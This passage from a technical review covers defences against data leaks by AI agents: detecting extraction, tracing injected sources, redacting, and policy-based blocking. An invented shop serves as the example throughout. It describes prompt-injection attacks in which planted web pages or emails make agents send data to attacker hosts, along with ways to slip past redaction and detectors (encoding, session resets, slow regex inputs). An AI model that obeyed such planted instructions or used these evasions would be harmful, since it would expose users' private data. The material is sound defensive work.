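The only test of running totals used 50 synthetic conversations written by the researchers. Each conversation had 20 turns, and four to eight of those turns contained an attempt to extract part of a secret. The running total flagged 90% of the conversations, at turn 9 on average. A judge that looked at each turn separately flagged 12%, planted credentials 6%, and exact string matching none. Because there were so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure is wide, from roughly 79% to 96%.

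The running total blocked nothing wrongly, but every conversation contained an attack, so this is weak evidence that it wouldn't block ordinary customers. It missed conversations where the attacks came early and the session ended before the total reached the threshold. An attacker could also start a new session to reset the total, unless the operator stores it across sessions.

Chauhan and Revankar looked for leaks in the agent's written output and did not cover credentials in tool arguments, which they call a severe blind spot. All six of the invented shop's leaks went out through a tool argument, the address of a web request. The same methods might work on web requests if the enforcement point applied them to each one before sending it, but the study didn't test this.

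### How many alarms are real

Suppose the invented shop has a detector that catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean requests. In 30 days, it would probably flag all 6 leaks, along with about 120 of the 11,994 clean requests. Only about one in 21 of those 126 alarms would be real. A guard model that wrote a rule for each alarm would write about 120 rules against clean requests.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are leaks, $t$ the share of leaks detected and $f$ the share of clean requests wrongly flagged, then

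$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For the shop, $\pi = 1/2{,}000$ and precision is 4.7%. Catching the 1% of leaks it now misses would barely raise precision. For half the alarms to be real, the shop would need to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.05%. Even the 0.8% rate in Chauhan and Revankar's table would produce about 96 false alarms.

This problem is hard to see in most published tests because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. At an adjusted attack rate of 2%, one of their own detectors raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. AlignmentCheck with the open model would raise about nine, despite its good ranking score. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same effect for a detector of planted instructions, whose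 precision fell from 89% when one text in ten contained an attack to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

Precision also depends on how much of the clean traffic resembles attacks. Abbasi and colleagues moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7% by changing only how many of the clean runs did so. In the invented shop, the courier requests are the clean traffic that resembles attacks. A detector could have a false-positive rate of 1% across all traffic and still flag 120 of the 180 courier requests. A guard model acting on those alarms would soon stop the deliveries.

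A second check needs different information, because running the same detector again would probably repeat its mistakes. If the shop acts only on requests that contain an order number and go to an unregistered recipient, it excludes the courier requests and still catches the six leaks. This assumes that the register is complete and that the agent sends order numbers in plain form.

### Tracing the source

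The order of events is the easiest clue to get, because the log already contains it. In the invented shop, it points to the supplier page. But if the agent visits that page whenever a customer asks about stock, and also reads an internal stock guide that someone has tampered with, the timing would point to the wrong source. A leak can also happen long after its cause when the agent stores data in memory. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent stores a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later.

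An agent may go wrong before the step that sends the data. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, looks up an order, decides on a refund and then issues it. An investigator who looked only at the refund call would miss the earlier decision and the planted instruction that led to it. Asking a model to find the responsible step from the transcript isn't reliable. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, though newer models may do better.

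Labels show the path the data took rather than the order of events. In the shop, they would trace the order number back to the order database. But the database didn't cause the leak, and a rule against reading it would stop the agent from doing its job. To find the cause, the guard model also has to trace the untrusted text. If the unknown host's address appears on the supplier page, that strongly links the page to the leak.

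Sometimes the source leaves no such text behind. For example, a planted email might instruct the agent to forward all later messages, and the forwarded messages would contain nothing from that email. For these cases, NeuroTaint asks a model whether the agent would have taken the action without the suspected source. NeuroTaint identified 37 of 40 such cases, using an average of 457 tokens per question. The model's answer is a prediction, since nobody has run the agent without the source to check it.

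The guard model can test the suspicion directly by restoring the state before the leak, replacing the suspected source with neutral text and letting the agent decide again. It uses simulated tools, since a real request would leak the data again. Agents don't always make the same choice twice, so the test needs many runs with the source and many without. Even if none of 20 runs without the supplier page leaked, the true leak rate without the page could still be as high as about 14%.

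*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks every step as it happens by re-running it. The re-run keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed but rewrites commands in outside text as descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." If the agent no longer makes the same tool call, the system blocks the original call. This stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded in 6.6% to 9.8% of 61 sampled cases. Tasks took about three times as long, and token use roughly doubled on one of the two models measured. With Llama 3.3 70B on travel tasks, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by roughly 20%, because the original and repeated runs often differed by chance.

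A guard model that investigates after the event can limit re-runs to suspected leaks. In the invented shop, re-running each case 20 times with the source and 20 times without it would take 5,040 runs for all 126 alarms, but only 240 for the six that pass the permission check.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a cheaper approximation. They remove one source $X$ at a time from the context $C$ and have a small model estimate how much less likely the action $Y$ becomes:

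$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

The method flags a source if it has more influence on the action than the user's request does. The result can be misleading if an attacker spreads instructions over two pages, since removing one leaves the other in place. The agent's own earlier reasoning can also preserve the instruction after the page is removed. Leaving that reasoning in the context raised the attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%. A fair re-run therefore has to either start before the agent read the suspected page or remove the reasoning it wrote afterwards.

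When two sources cause a leak together, Shah removes different combinations of sources and averages each source's contribution. He tested the method only on synthetic cases where he had planted the causes. In one case with two equal causes, it assigned them contributions of 0.44 and 0.45.

Even a clear result shows only that a source influenced the agent, not that anything improper happened. In the invented shop, removing the courier's tracking page might also stop the courier requests, because the agent gets the address from that page. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a more informative comparison, which repeats the step with every combination of user request (original or masked) and source (original or cleaned). If the action still happens when the user's request is masked but stops when the source is cleaned, the source probably caused it.

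Finding planted instructions on the page doesn't confirm a leak, because an agent can read them and ignore them. In the test set of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), most planted instructions failed even without a detector. A leak can also occur after a clean scan. The attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as those they caught.

### The minimum evidence

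The evidence about the destination and the evidence about the source can differ in strength, so the guard model should assess them separately. In the invented shop, the log and the register may be enough to pass on a case against the unknown host while the supplier page is still only a suspect. Activating a rule requires further tests, but a case should contain at least the following before the guard model drafts one:

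- The outbound record, with the time, the full content and the final destination after any redirects.
- The protected record that left, identified by a matching string, a planted marker, or a label together with a comparison of the content. A judge's opinion alone is not enough.
- The list of permitted recipients, with confirmation from someone responsible for the data if the destination is merely unlisted.
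- A count of legitimate requests that carried the same kind of data or went to the same destination in the same period.
- For a case against a source, a saved copy of what the agent read, since an attacker can change the page later, and the text or label path that connects it to the leak.
- Also for a case against a source, the results of repeated re-runs with and without it, including the number of runs and any other sources that remain possible.

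## Redacting what leaves the system

Once a guard model has confirmed a leak, redaction is often the least disruptive response, because the agent can carry on with everything except the sensitive part. If a reply to one customer includes another customer's phone number, software can remove the number and send the rest. This works well when an agent shares too much by accident, but less well when it is following an attacker's instructions, because it may then disguise the data so that the software doesn't recognise it.

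### Replacing a value and restoring it later

Software first normalises the text by converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. For example, it decodes the special characters in a web address, ignores capitalisation and treats "1234-5678" and "1234 5678" as the same number.

One or more detectors then mark the spans, or stretches of text, that look sensitive, and two detectors may mark overlapping spans. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which software works through the text from the start, chooses the longer of two spans that start at the same point, and skips any span that overlaps one it has already accepted. The software replaces each value with a typed placeholder such as PERSON_1 or PHONE_NUMBER_2. A repeated value gets the same placeholder each time, so a model can still tell that two sentences are about the same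 person, which a plain "REDACTED" would hide. Only exact matches count as repeats, so "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 while "Andre" on its own becomes PERSON_2.

The software keeps a table matching placeholders to real values outside the agent, and substitutes the real value when an approved tool needs it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes how this works for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. An agent can copy customers' contact details from one tool to another while handling only placeholders, because the client software looks up the real values for the second tool. The software has to check where the data is going before it fills in real values. Otherwise, planted instructions could make the agent send the placeholder PERSON_1 to an attacker's host, and the software would replace it with the person's name.

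Models sometimes alter placeholders or make up new ones. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two small models write summaries and reply letters from redacted documents. In UK English, his software left only one of its placeholders unrestored across 760 answers, but the answers also contained 21 placeholders it had never issued. In Russian, it restored only about 95% of name placeholders correctly, and most of the errors were surnames in the wrong grammatical form. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter system that restores a placeholder only if it appears in the table and passes further checks, and leaves all others unresolved. An unresolved placeholder in a tool call is a good reason to hold the action, since the tool would otherwise receive a meaningless value.

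Realistic substitutes are an alternative to placeholders. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), for example, shifts dates by a fixed amount, so a model can still add days to a date and the software can convert the result back. But if restoration fails, a reader may mistake the substitute for the real value.

### Tool results, tool arguments and the final reply

Redacting a tool's result before the agent reads it gives the widest protection. The agent can't repeat a value it has never seen, so the value stays out of its replies, memory and messages to other agents, and out of the provider's systems if the company rents the model. But the agent can't reason about a hidden value either. If it sees only POSTCODE_1, it can't tell whether a parcel has reached the right town. The system in *AgentPrivArena* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving tool results unchanged and checking each outbound write, which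 it can pass, block or restate in more general terms.

Redacting tool arguments keeps data from outside recipients while letting the agent use it internally. Software can do this fairly precisely because each value in the arguments usually has its own typed field, whereas results and files mix values with free text. However, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that tool arguments don't identify a recipient. A web address includes a host, but a call that files a support ticket doesn't show who will read the ticket. The operator therefore has to record who receives the data sent to each tool.

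Redacting the final reply protects other people's data from the user, but it does nothing about data the agent has already sent elsewhere. Redaction should also depend on who is reading, since a customer should be able to see their own order number. Memory needs similar protection, because El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks through shared memory in 46.7% of runs, well above the rate for final outputs.

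### How much each method finds

Searching for exact values works best when the operator has a list of them. In the invented shop, software could look up each long number in the order database and redact only real order numbers. Names are harder because some are also ordinary words. A search for a customer called June would also match the month.

A regular expression can find data in a fixed format without a list. It describes a text pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits, and can also require certain words nearby. The date-of-birth pattern used by Yashwant and colleagues removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment dates stay in the text.

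Checksums help to exclude random digits. Many official numbers contain a digit calculated from the others, so software can repeat the calculation and check the result. But a card number with one mistyped digit fails this test and may still reveal most of the real number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore recommend recognising such numbers from context first and applying checksums afterwards. Context also helps to avoid false matches, such as a sixteen-digit order number that happens to pass the card checksum.

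Trained entity recognisers learn from labelled examples to mark names, addresses and other personal data. A general language model can mark the same data by following written instructions. It can also rewrite the whole passage, which may remove revealing details that have no fixed form but may also change the facts.

The table below compares detectors in three tests from 2026. The résumé figures are from Yashwant and colleagues, the UK document figures from Beskorovainyi, and the card number figures from Hsu and Berlin at Cisco. Presidio is a widely used open-source redaction tool, and the two GLiNER models and GLiNER Guard are trained recognisers.

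| Detector | Test set | Sensitive values found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats and the applicant's known name | 100 synthetic résumés | 88.9% | None of 600 ordinary terms |
| The same with a name recogniser | 100 synthetic résumés | 100% | None of 600 ordinary terms |
| Fixed formats with checksums | 1,000 synthetic UK documents | 90.7% of identifiers, no names | None |
| Presidio | 1,000 synthetic UK documents | 92.5% of identifiers, 58.5% of names, addresses and organisations | 21.0% of redactions |
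| GLiNER Guard | 1,000 synthetic UK documents | 95.4% of identifiers, 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations | 5.2% of redactions |
| Cisco's detector | Card numbers in AI4Privacy, a synthetic multilingual set | 97.6% | At most 0.1% of real chats |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | Card numbers in AI4Privacy | 68.5% | At most 0.1% of real chats |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | Card numbers in AI4Privacy | 56.8% | At most 0.1% of real chats |

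On the résumés, searching for fixed formats missed the names of all 100 referees, which the software couldn't have known in advance. The name recogniser found them all and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with nine seconds for a typical model call. But the perfect score probably reflects the choice of résumés more than the recogniser's ability. They all had the same layout, and the researchers had already added a list of exceptions to stop the recogniser from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

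Presidio also scored 100% on those résumés, with some added patterns. It did far worse on a harder test in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data. Presidio found 23% of the items written out in full and 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial items. For the most sensitive types, including medical information and criminal offences, Presidio found 7% and the two language models found 74% and 77%.

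Recall also depends on who labels the test data. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the social security numbers in AI4Privacy when scored against their own labels, but 24% when scored against the data set's original labels. They had removed many of the original labels because nothing in the text indicated what kind of number each one marked. Removing them seems reasonable, but it means the detector did best on labels that followed the same definitions as its training data.

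They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chats. If the invented shop's requests resembled those chats, there would be up to 12 false matches per type of data in 30 days. Some detectors are much less precise. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 64% to 67% of the personal data in legal and medical texts, but only 25% to 27% of the spans it marked were correct. Using it for automatic redaction could remove a lot of harmless text.

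High recall per value can still leave many documents exposed. If a document contains $n$ sensitive values and a detector finds each one independently with probability $r$, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1-r^n.$$

The UK documents in Beskorovainyi's test contained about 26 such values on average. A detector with 98% recall would miss at least one value in about 41% of documents of that length. GLiNER Guard left at least one complete value visible in 58.3% of the documents overall, 38.3% of the clean ones, and 86.0% of those with typos and unusual number formats. Beskorovainyi's own software, which combines GLiNER Guard with extra rules and masks every repetition of a name it has found, reduced the overall figure to 0.2%. But he developed it on documents from the same generator, so it may well do worse on real documents.

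### Identifying people after redaction

Even if a detector finds every name, the remaining facts may identify someone. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this with patient profiles from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They assumed an attacker knew three facts from a profile. They then reworded those facts and searched the collection for the best match. The search found the right profile 92% of the time with no redaction and 79% after Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal data.

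The paper's headline figure is that 74% of the information survived the Azure tool. By the same measure, only 85% survived with no redaction, because the measure is imperfect. Much of what survived the tool was medical detail it was never meant to remove. The 79% figure is therefore better evidence of the risk to individuals.

Rewriting gave more protection. When GPT-4o repeatedly guessed personal attributes from the text and then rewrote it to hide them, the search found the right profile 54% of the time. But the rewritten profiles were less useful. A model answering the exam questions scored 69% with the original profiles, 62% with the rewritten ones and 44% with none, so rewriting removed more than a quarter of the profiles' benefit.

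Agents with web search make such attacks easier because the attacker no longer needs to know anything about the person beforehand. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) then tested 12 model configurations, 11 of them with web search, on 143 synthetic interviews, which were based on real people so that each answer could be checked. The average success rate was 75.1% on the original interviews, 62.0% after Presidio masked the named entities, and 45.9% after a model also paraphrased the text. Even with the names masked, at least one configuration identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

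These rates don't apply to the general population, because the people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit and the sample included only interviews that at least one configuration had already solved. Masking helped so little because the useful clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time, and Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Wen and Li also used the searches from earlier attacks to train a small model to find such phrases. Removing these phrases changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced the average success rate to 35.1%.

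In the shop example, a message about "the customer in the village who ordered a wheelchair ramp on Tuesday" could identify the person even though it contains no name or order number. The guard model could also redact the village or the product, but a supplier might need to know the product.

A sensitive value can also get past redaction if the agent paraphrases or encodes it, since normalisation reverses only the encodings its designers anticipated. If an attacker controls the agent's instructions, finding no recognisable value in its output is weak evidence that the output is safe.

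### Patterns that are too broad, too narrow or too slow

A guard model that writes its own patterns can introduce further errors. Suppose the invented shop's order numbers have eight digits and the six leaked ones all begin with 2026. A pattern for any long run of digits would also remove phone numbers and product codes. A pattern for "2026" followed by four digits would stop all six known leaks but miss an order number from December 2025. The guard model would find neither mistake if it tested the pattern only on the leaked examples.

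*From IOCs to Regex* (2026) describes a system in which language models write regular expressions to detect cyberattacks, with a check for patterns that are too broad. The check counts how many specific strings from the evidence each pattern includes, so a pattern that matches any text containing "cmd" would score poorly. Most average scores were above three. A pattern with a high score is less likely to be too broad, but the score doesn't measure how much harmless text the pattern matches.

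To catch redaction patterns that are too broad, the operator needs a collection of known clean text that includes prices, dates, phone numbers and tracking codes. Software can run each new pattern on this text and reject the pattern if it changes anything. To catch patterns that are too narrow, a second collection should contain sensitive values in forms the guard model hasn't seen, such as older order numbers and numbers with spaces.

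Some patterns match the right text but take far too long on certain inputs. Many regular-expression engines use backtracking: they try one way of dividing the text among the parts of the pattern and, if it fails, go back and try another. According to *PUFFERDOS* (2026), the number of attempts can grow as $n^{k-1}$ if $k$ repeated parts in a row can all match the same $n$ characters, and as $2^n$ if one repetition is inside another.

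*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a test of a search feature written by a language model, in which one such pattern took 0.07 milliseconds on 10 characters, 208 on 25 and 6,655 on 30. Between 20 and 30 characters, the time roughly doubled with each extra character. At that rate, 40 characters would take nearly two hours. Slow patterns have also caused outages at large services, including a 34-minute one at Stack Overflow in 2016 and a 27-minute one at Cloudflare in 2019, according to *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026).

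The risk is serious for an enforcement point because every action passes through it, so an attacker who plants a string that triggers the slow case could stall the agent for all users. Asking a model to review the pattern may not help. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code written by ChatGPT, lists this flaw among the few that ChatGPT failed to recognise even when asked. Newer models may do better, but an operator can avoid relying on them by restricting how patterns work.

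The most dependable restriction is to use an engine that follows all possible matches at once instead of backtracking. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, but it can't support some features, such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. The operator can limit the guard model further by having it only fill in a template, for example with the type of data, the number of digits and the permitted separators, from which software builds the pattern.

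A time limit is still useful as a backup, as long as the enforcement point holds the action when time runs out. If it let the action through, an attacker could bypass redaction with a slow input. Limiting the length of each input also helps, but the software must check long texts in overlapping pieces so that it doesn't miss a value that spans two pieces.

### Redacting order numbers in the invented shop

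The simplest rule for the invented shop would redact order numbers in every outbound request. Over the 30 days, it would have changed 186 requests. Six of these were leaks, and the courier needed the order number in the other 180. The rule would have stopped every known leak, but about 97% of its changes would have been false blocks.

With the courier's host exempted, the rule matches only the six leaks. It now applies when a request contains an order number and is going to any host other than the courier's. The exemption should cover only order numbers, because the courier doesn't need, for example, a customer's payment details.

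The shop could get the same result by giving the agent placeholders from the start instead of order numbers. The enforcement point would restore the numbers for the order database, the courier and the customer who placed the order. Any other host would receive only a placeholder, even if no rule mentioned that host. This would take more work to set up, because the shop would have to register every tool that needs a real number.

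With either design, the agent's requests to a new courier would go out with a placeholder instead of the order number until someone added the courier's host. The shop might not notice until parcels failed to arrive, whereas a refused request would produce an immediate error. The enforcement point should therefore tell the agent and the staff whenever it changes a request.

Redaction also leaves the connection to the unknown host open. The host would no longer receive the six order numbers, but it would still receive the rest of each request, which might include a customer's name or a description of what they bought.

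## Blocking a source or a destination

In the invented shop, blocking the unknown host would stop the agent from contacting it, which redaction still allows. Blocking the supplier page would stop the agent from reading it again. Either block would also stop legitimate work that depends on the blocked page or host, so the guard model has to decide how much to block, for whom and for how long.

### Choosing the scope

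A guard model can block something as small as one memory entry or as large as a whole web domain. A larger block is harder to get around, but it usually interrupts more work.

| Blocked item | How the leak could continue | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One memory entry | The agent reads the original source again and stores a new entry | Tasks that rely on the stored fact |
| One document or page | The attacker puts the same text on another page | Tasks that need the page |
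| One sender | The attacker writes from a new address | Ordinary mail from that sender |
| One tool | The agent reaches the same destination with another tool | Every other use of the tool |
| One host | The attacker moves to another host | Every page and service on the host |
| A whole domain | The attacker registers a new domain | Every host under the domain |

An attacker who owns a domain can create new host names under it for free, so blocking one host name achieves little. Blocking the domain at least forces the attacker to register another. But if the attacker's page is on a hosting service where thousands of unrelated sites share a domain, blocking the domain would block all of those sites too. A reasonable rule of thumb is to block the largest item that the attacker alone controls.

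Blocking a tool is usually too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that as long as an agent may send email, planted instructions can make it leak data in a plausible message. An operator who can only switch tools on or off has to give up email or accept that risk.

A block can apply to one task, one user or everyone. If a customer uploads a document with planted instructions, blocking it for that customer may be enough. But the agent may visit the supplier page for any customer who asks about stock. Blocking the page only for the customer whose chat leaked would do almost nothing, since the next leak would probably come from someone else's chat.

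A block that lasts for the rest of one task does little damage if the guard model is wrong, and it gives staff time to investigate. A longer block suits a destination with no known legitimate use. A block on a source page that its owner may repair should have an end date.

Short-lived permissions can also slow agents down. In one test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, five agents worked together to assess drug side effects, and approval to query a government database lasted only for the agent session that had obtained it. This caused 40 refusals in 15 trials. The agents asked for approval after each refusal and still answered every question correctly, but the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59.

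### Cleaning up after a block

Blocking a source stops only later reads of it. What the agent has already read stays in its context, and the model processes that context again each time it chooses an action. After the shop blocked the supplier page, an agent that had already read the page could still follow the page's instructions and send data to a host that no rule covers.

The safest response is to end the session and start a new one from the user's original request. The new session shouldn't begin with the old agent's summary of its work, because the summary may repeat the planted instructions. But the new agent needs a record of the actions already taken, or it might repeat a refund. The enforcement point's log is a better source for this record than the old agent's notes, as long as the operator copies only the type and result of each action and no free text.

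Memory is harder to clean because an agent may have stored the instructions in its own words, which a search for the page's text would miss. If the operator keeps a record of which events could have influenced which, software can start from the supplier page and list every memory entry written after the agent read it. Like labels, this method will probably mark many harmless entries, so it makes sense to quarantine every listed entry and then let staff restore the harmless ones. The search also has to cover other agents that received messages from this one.

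Agents that share less memory from the start leave less to clean up. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that served several people from one shared memory, so health details from a private chat could surface when a manager asked about scheduling. The researchers split it into four agents with separate memories. They let the agents query one another in only four of the 12 possible directions and kept these exchanges out of every agent's memory.

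A block or a new session can't retrieve data that has already leaked. If the data included a password or an access key, the operator has to revoke it and check whether anyone has used it. The operator should end the compromised session before issuing a replacement, since the same agent could leak that too. Order numbers are harder to revoke, so the invented shop could instead ask for a second detail, such as a postcode, before letting anyone change one of the six affected orders.

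### Blocking a combination

The supplier page, an order number and an outside host are all harmless on their own. A rule can leave each of them available and refuse only a dangerous combination. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, an enforcement system that checks rules of this kind before each action. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. One of them is

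$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a).$$

It denies an action $a$ if the action sends something to an outside recipient, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data.

To check the last two conditions, FORGE keeps a graph of the messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. The graph links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Some events are untrusted or sensitive from the start, such as the contents of an outside document or a confidential file. Further rules then pass these labels along the links:

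$$\text{Tainted}(e) \leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e,e') \wedge \text{Tainted}(e').$$

An event $e$ is therefore tainted if it depends on a tainted event $e'$, no matter how many steps separate $e$ from the original untrusted input. A matching rule tracks sensitive data through dependencies in the same way.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains planted instructions to send internal data to a stranger. The agent opens the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email the stranger. The email depends on both files, so it carries both labels, and FORGE blocks it. If the agent had never opened the confidential file, it could have emailed the vendor's document to anyone.

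The agent could also have emailed the confidential file to an outsider if it had read nothing untrusted beforehand. This exception lets users send out their own files, but the rule doesn't stop an agent from sharing too much by mistake. The scheduling agent in *AgentLeak*, which passed on a patient's complete record without any attack, would need a different rule.

The researchers tested the policy with GPT-4.1 mini in five trials of one attack. The planted text claimed that an executive had authorised a compliance audit. With only a prompt telling the agent not to send data out as a defence, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With the Datalog policy, the agent tried to send six emails to outside addresses, and FORGE blocked all of them. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent kept working after each refusal.

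In the same trials, the agent also had an ordinary task, emailing a report to a colleague, and completed it every time. Because the policy only restricts email to outsiders, the trials didn't measure how often it would block legitimate outside email.

A larger test on AgentDojo gives a better idea of false blocks, although it used two other policies. One was modelled on FIDES, the Microsoft system that labels data with its permitted readers. This policy refuses any consequential action, such as sending or deleting something, once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. It also refuses to send confidential data to destinations that aren't cleared for it.

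The researchers' own provenance policy instead checks where each part of an action came from. Even after the agent has read untrusted text, it may send an email if the recipient's address came from a trusted source, such as the user's request or the operator's records, and the user has consented to that kind of action. After reading untrusted text, the agent may open an unfamiliar web address only if the user asked it to browse and the address carries no data from the agent's context.

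In all the results below, the agent was GPT-4o. It saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Policy modelled on FIDES | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
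| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks. The success rates were 0.6% and 0.9%, a difference that means little. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without those, the rates were 0.3% and 0.2%, and all the remaining successes were in the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check. In one, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel.

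The policies differed much more in how they affected normal work. Agents using the provenance policy completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks as those using the policy modelled on FIDES, but about a quarter fewer than the agent with no added defence. Agents often failed to recover from a refusal. They completed 36 of the 151 ordinary runs that included a refusal under the provenance policy, and 10 of 287 under the FIDES policy. An operator would accept that much lost work only if the risk of a leak were serious.

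Code can bypass FORGE, for example by opening a raw network connection. Deployers also have to finalize the policy before the agent starts work, so the researchers didn't test a guard model that adds Datalog rules after a leak.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The 33.2% in the table probably understates how well FIDES can work. The researchers applied its policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, which reads every tool result directly, whereas FIDES has its own planner, the component that chooses the next action. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. A standard agent reads the emails before it decides to send anything, so a planted instruction could change the recipient. FIDES stores the emails in a variable that the planner can't read. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary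 into another variable, and the planner sends the contents of that variable to the colleague. Planted text could still distort the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask the second model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the operator may decide that the planner can safely act on it.

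With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. The gain depends on the task. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planner has to read the list, so untrusted text still enters its context.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both systems build on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, a model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and software checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

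FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent plans, which is a large project for a company that already uses an agent. FORGE checks the agent's actions without changing how it plans, so it would be easier to add after a leak.

### What a refusal can reveal

None of these systems hides everything. Costa and colleagues note that an outsider who can see the order in which an agent calls its tools may still learn something from its choices. To prevent this entirely, their system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. A refusal can also leak information, because the outsider may be able to work out the reason for it.

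Research on statistical databases dealt with this problem long before language models. Such a database answers questions about groups, such as a total or a maximum, but is supposed to hide the individual values. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the database refuses.

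Three numbers that add up to 15 can't all be smaller than 5. If the largest were 8, the answer would not reveal any one person's number, so the database would have given it. The answer would expose an individual value only if the largest number were exactly 5, because then all three would have to be 5. So the refusal tells the user that

$$d_1=d_2=d_3=5.$$

To avoid this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that the decision to refuse may depend on the new question and earlier questions and answers, but not on the secret data. The user could then predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the database would refuse to give the maximum after giving the sum, whatever the three numbers were. The database would therefore refuse many questions that would have been safe to answer. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial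 Threat* describes a later method that also avoids leaks through refusals and handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other queries.

A guard model can make the same mistake. Suppose the invented shop looks up every eight-digit number in its order database and blocks replies that contain another customer's order number. An attacker could find real order numbers by asking the agent to repeat one number after another and noting which ones it refuses. The shop could instead block every eight-digit number except the order numbers of the customer in the chat. Refusals would then reveal nothing, because customers already know their own order numbers, but the shop would also block some harmless numbers, such as eight-digit product codes.

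Labels can also leak information. If the shop marks the result of an order search as sensitive only when the search finds something, a later refusal could reveal that a certain person placed an order. The shop can avoid this by marking every result from the order database as sensitive, even an empty one.

### Wording the block notice

An agent needs some explanation of a refusal, or it may keep trying the same action. When FORGE blocks an email under the three-condition policy, its notice names the blocked call, states that the email would send out sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and advises against emailing outside addresses. This helps an honest agent, but if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, it could repeat the notice to the attacker.

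The notice should therefore name the type of action and a permitted alternative, but leave out the matched value, the pattern and the record that triggered the block. For the invented shop, "This address needs staff approval" would be enough, and the agent would receive the same words whether or not the request contained a real order number. A notice such as "Blocked because the address contains another customer's order number" would confirm an attacker's guess. The full reason should go in a log that staff can read but the agent can't.

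A notice can specify the correction without repeating the secret. In the OpenClaw test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a manager's agent asked when someone was free. The model's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with the person's parents. FORGE blocked the draft and returned a notice to remove all reasons and event names and give only the times. The model then received only its rejected draft and this notice, and it produced a plain list of times. However, a language model had to judge whether the draft contained reasons, so the check could miss a cleverly worded reason.

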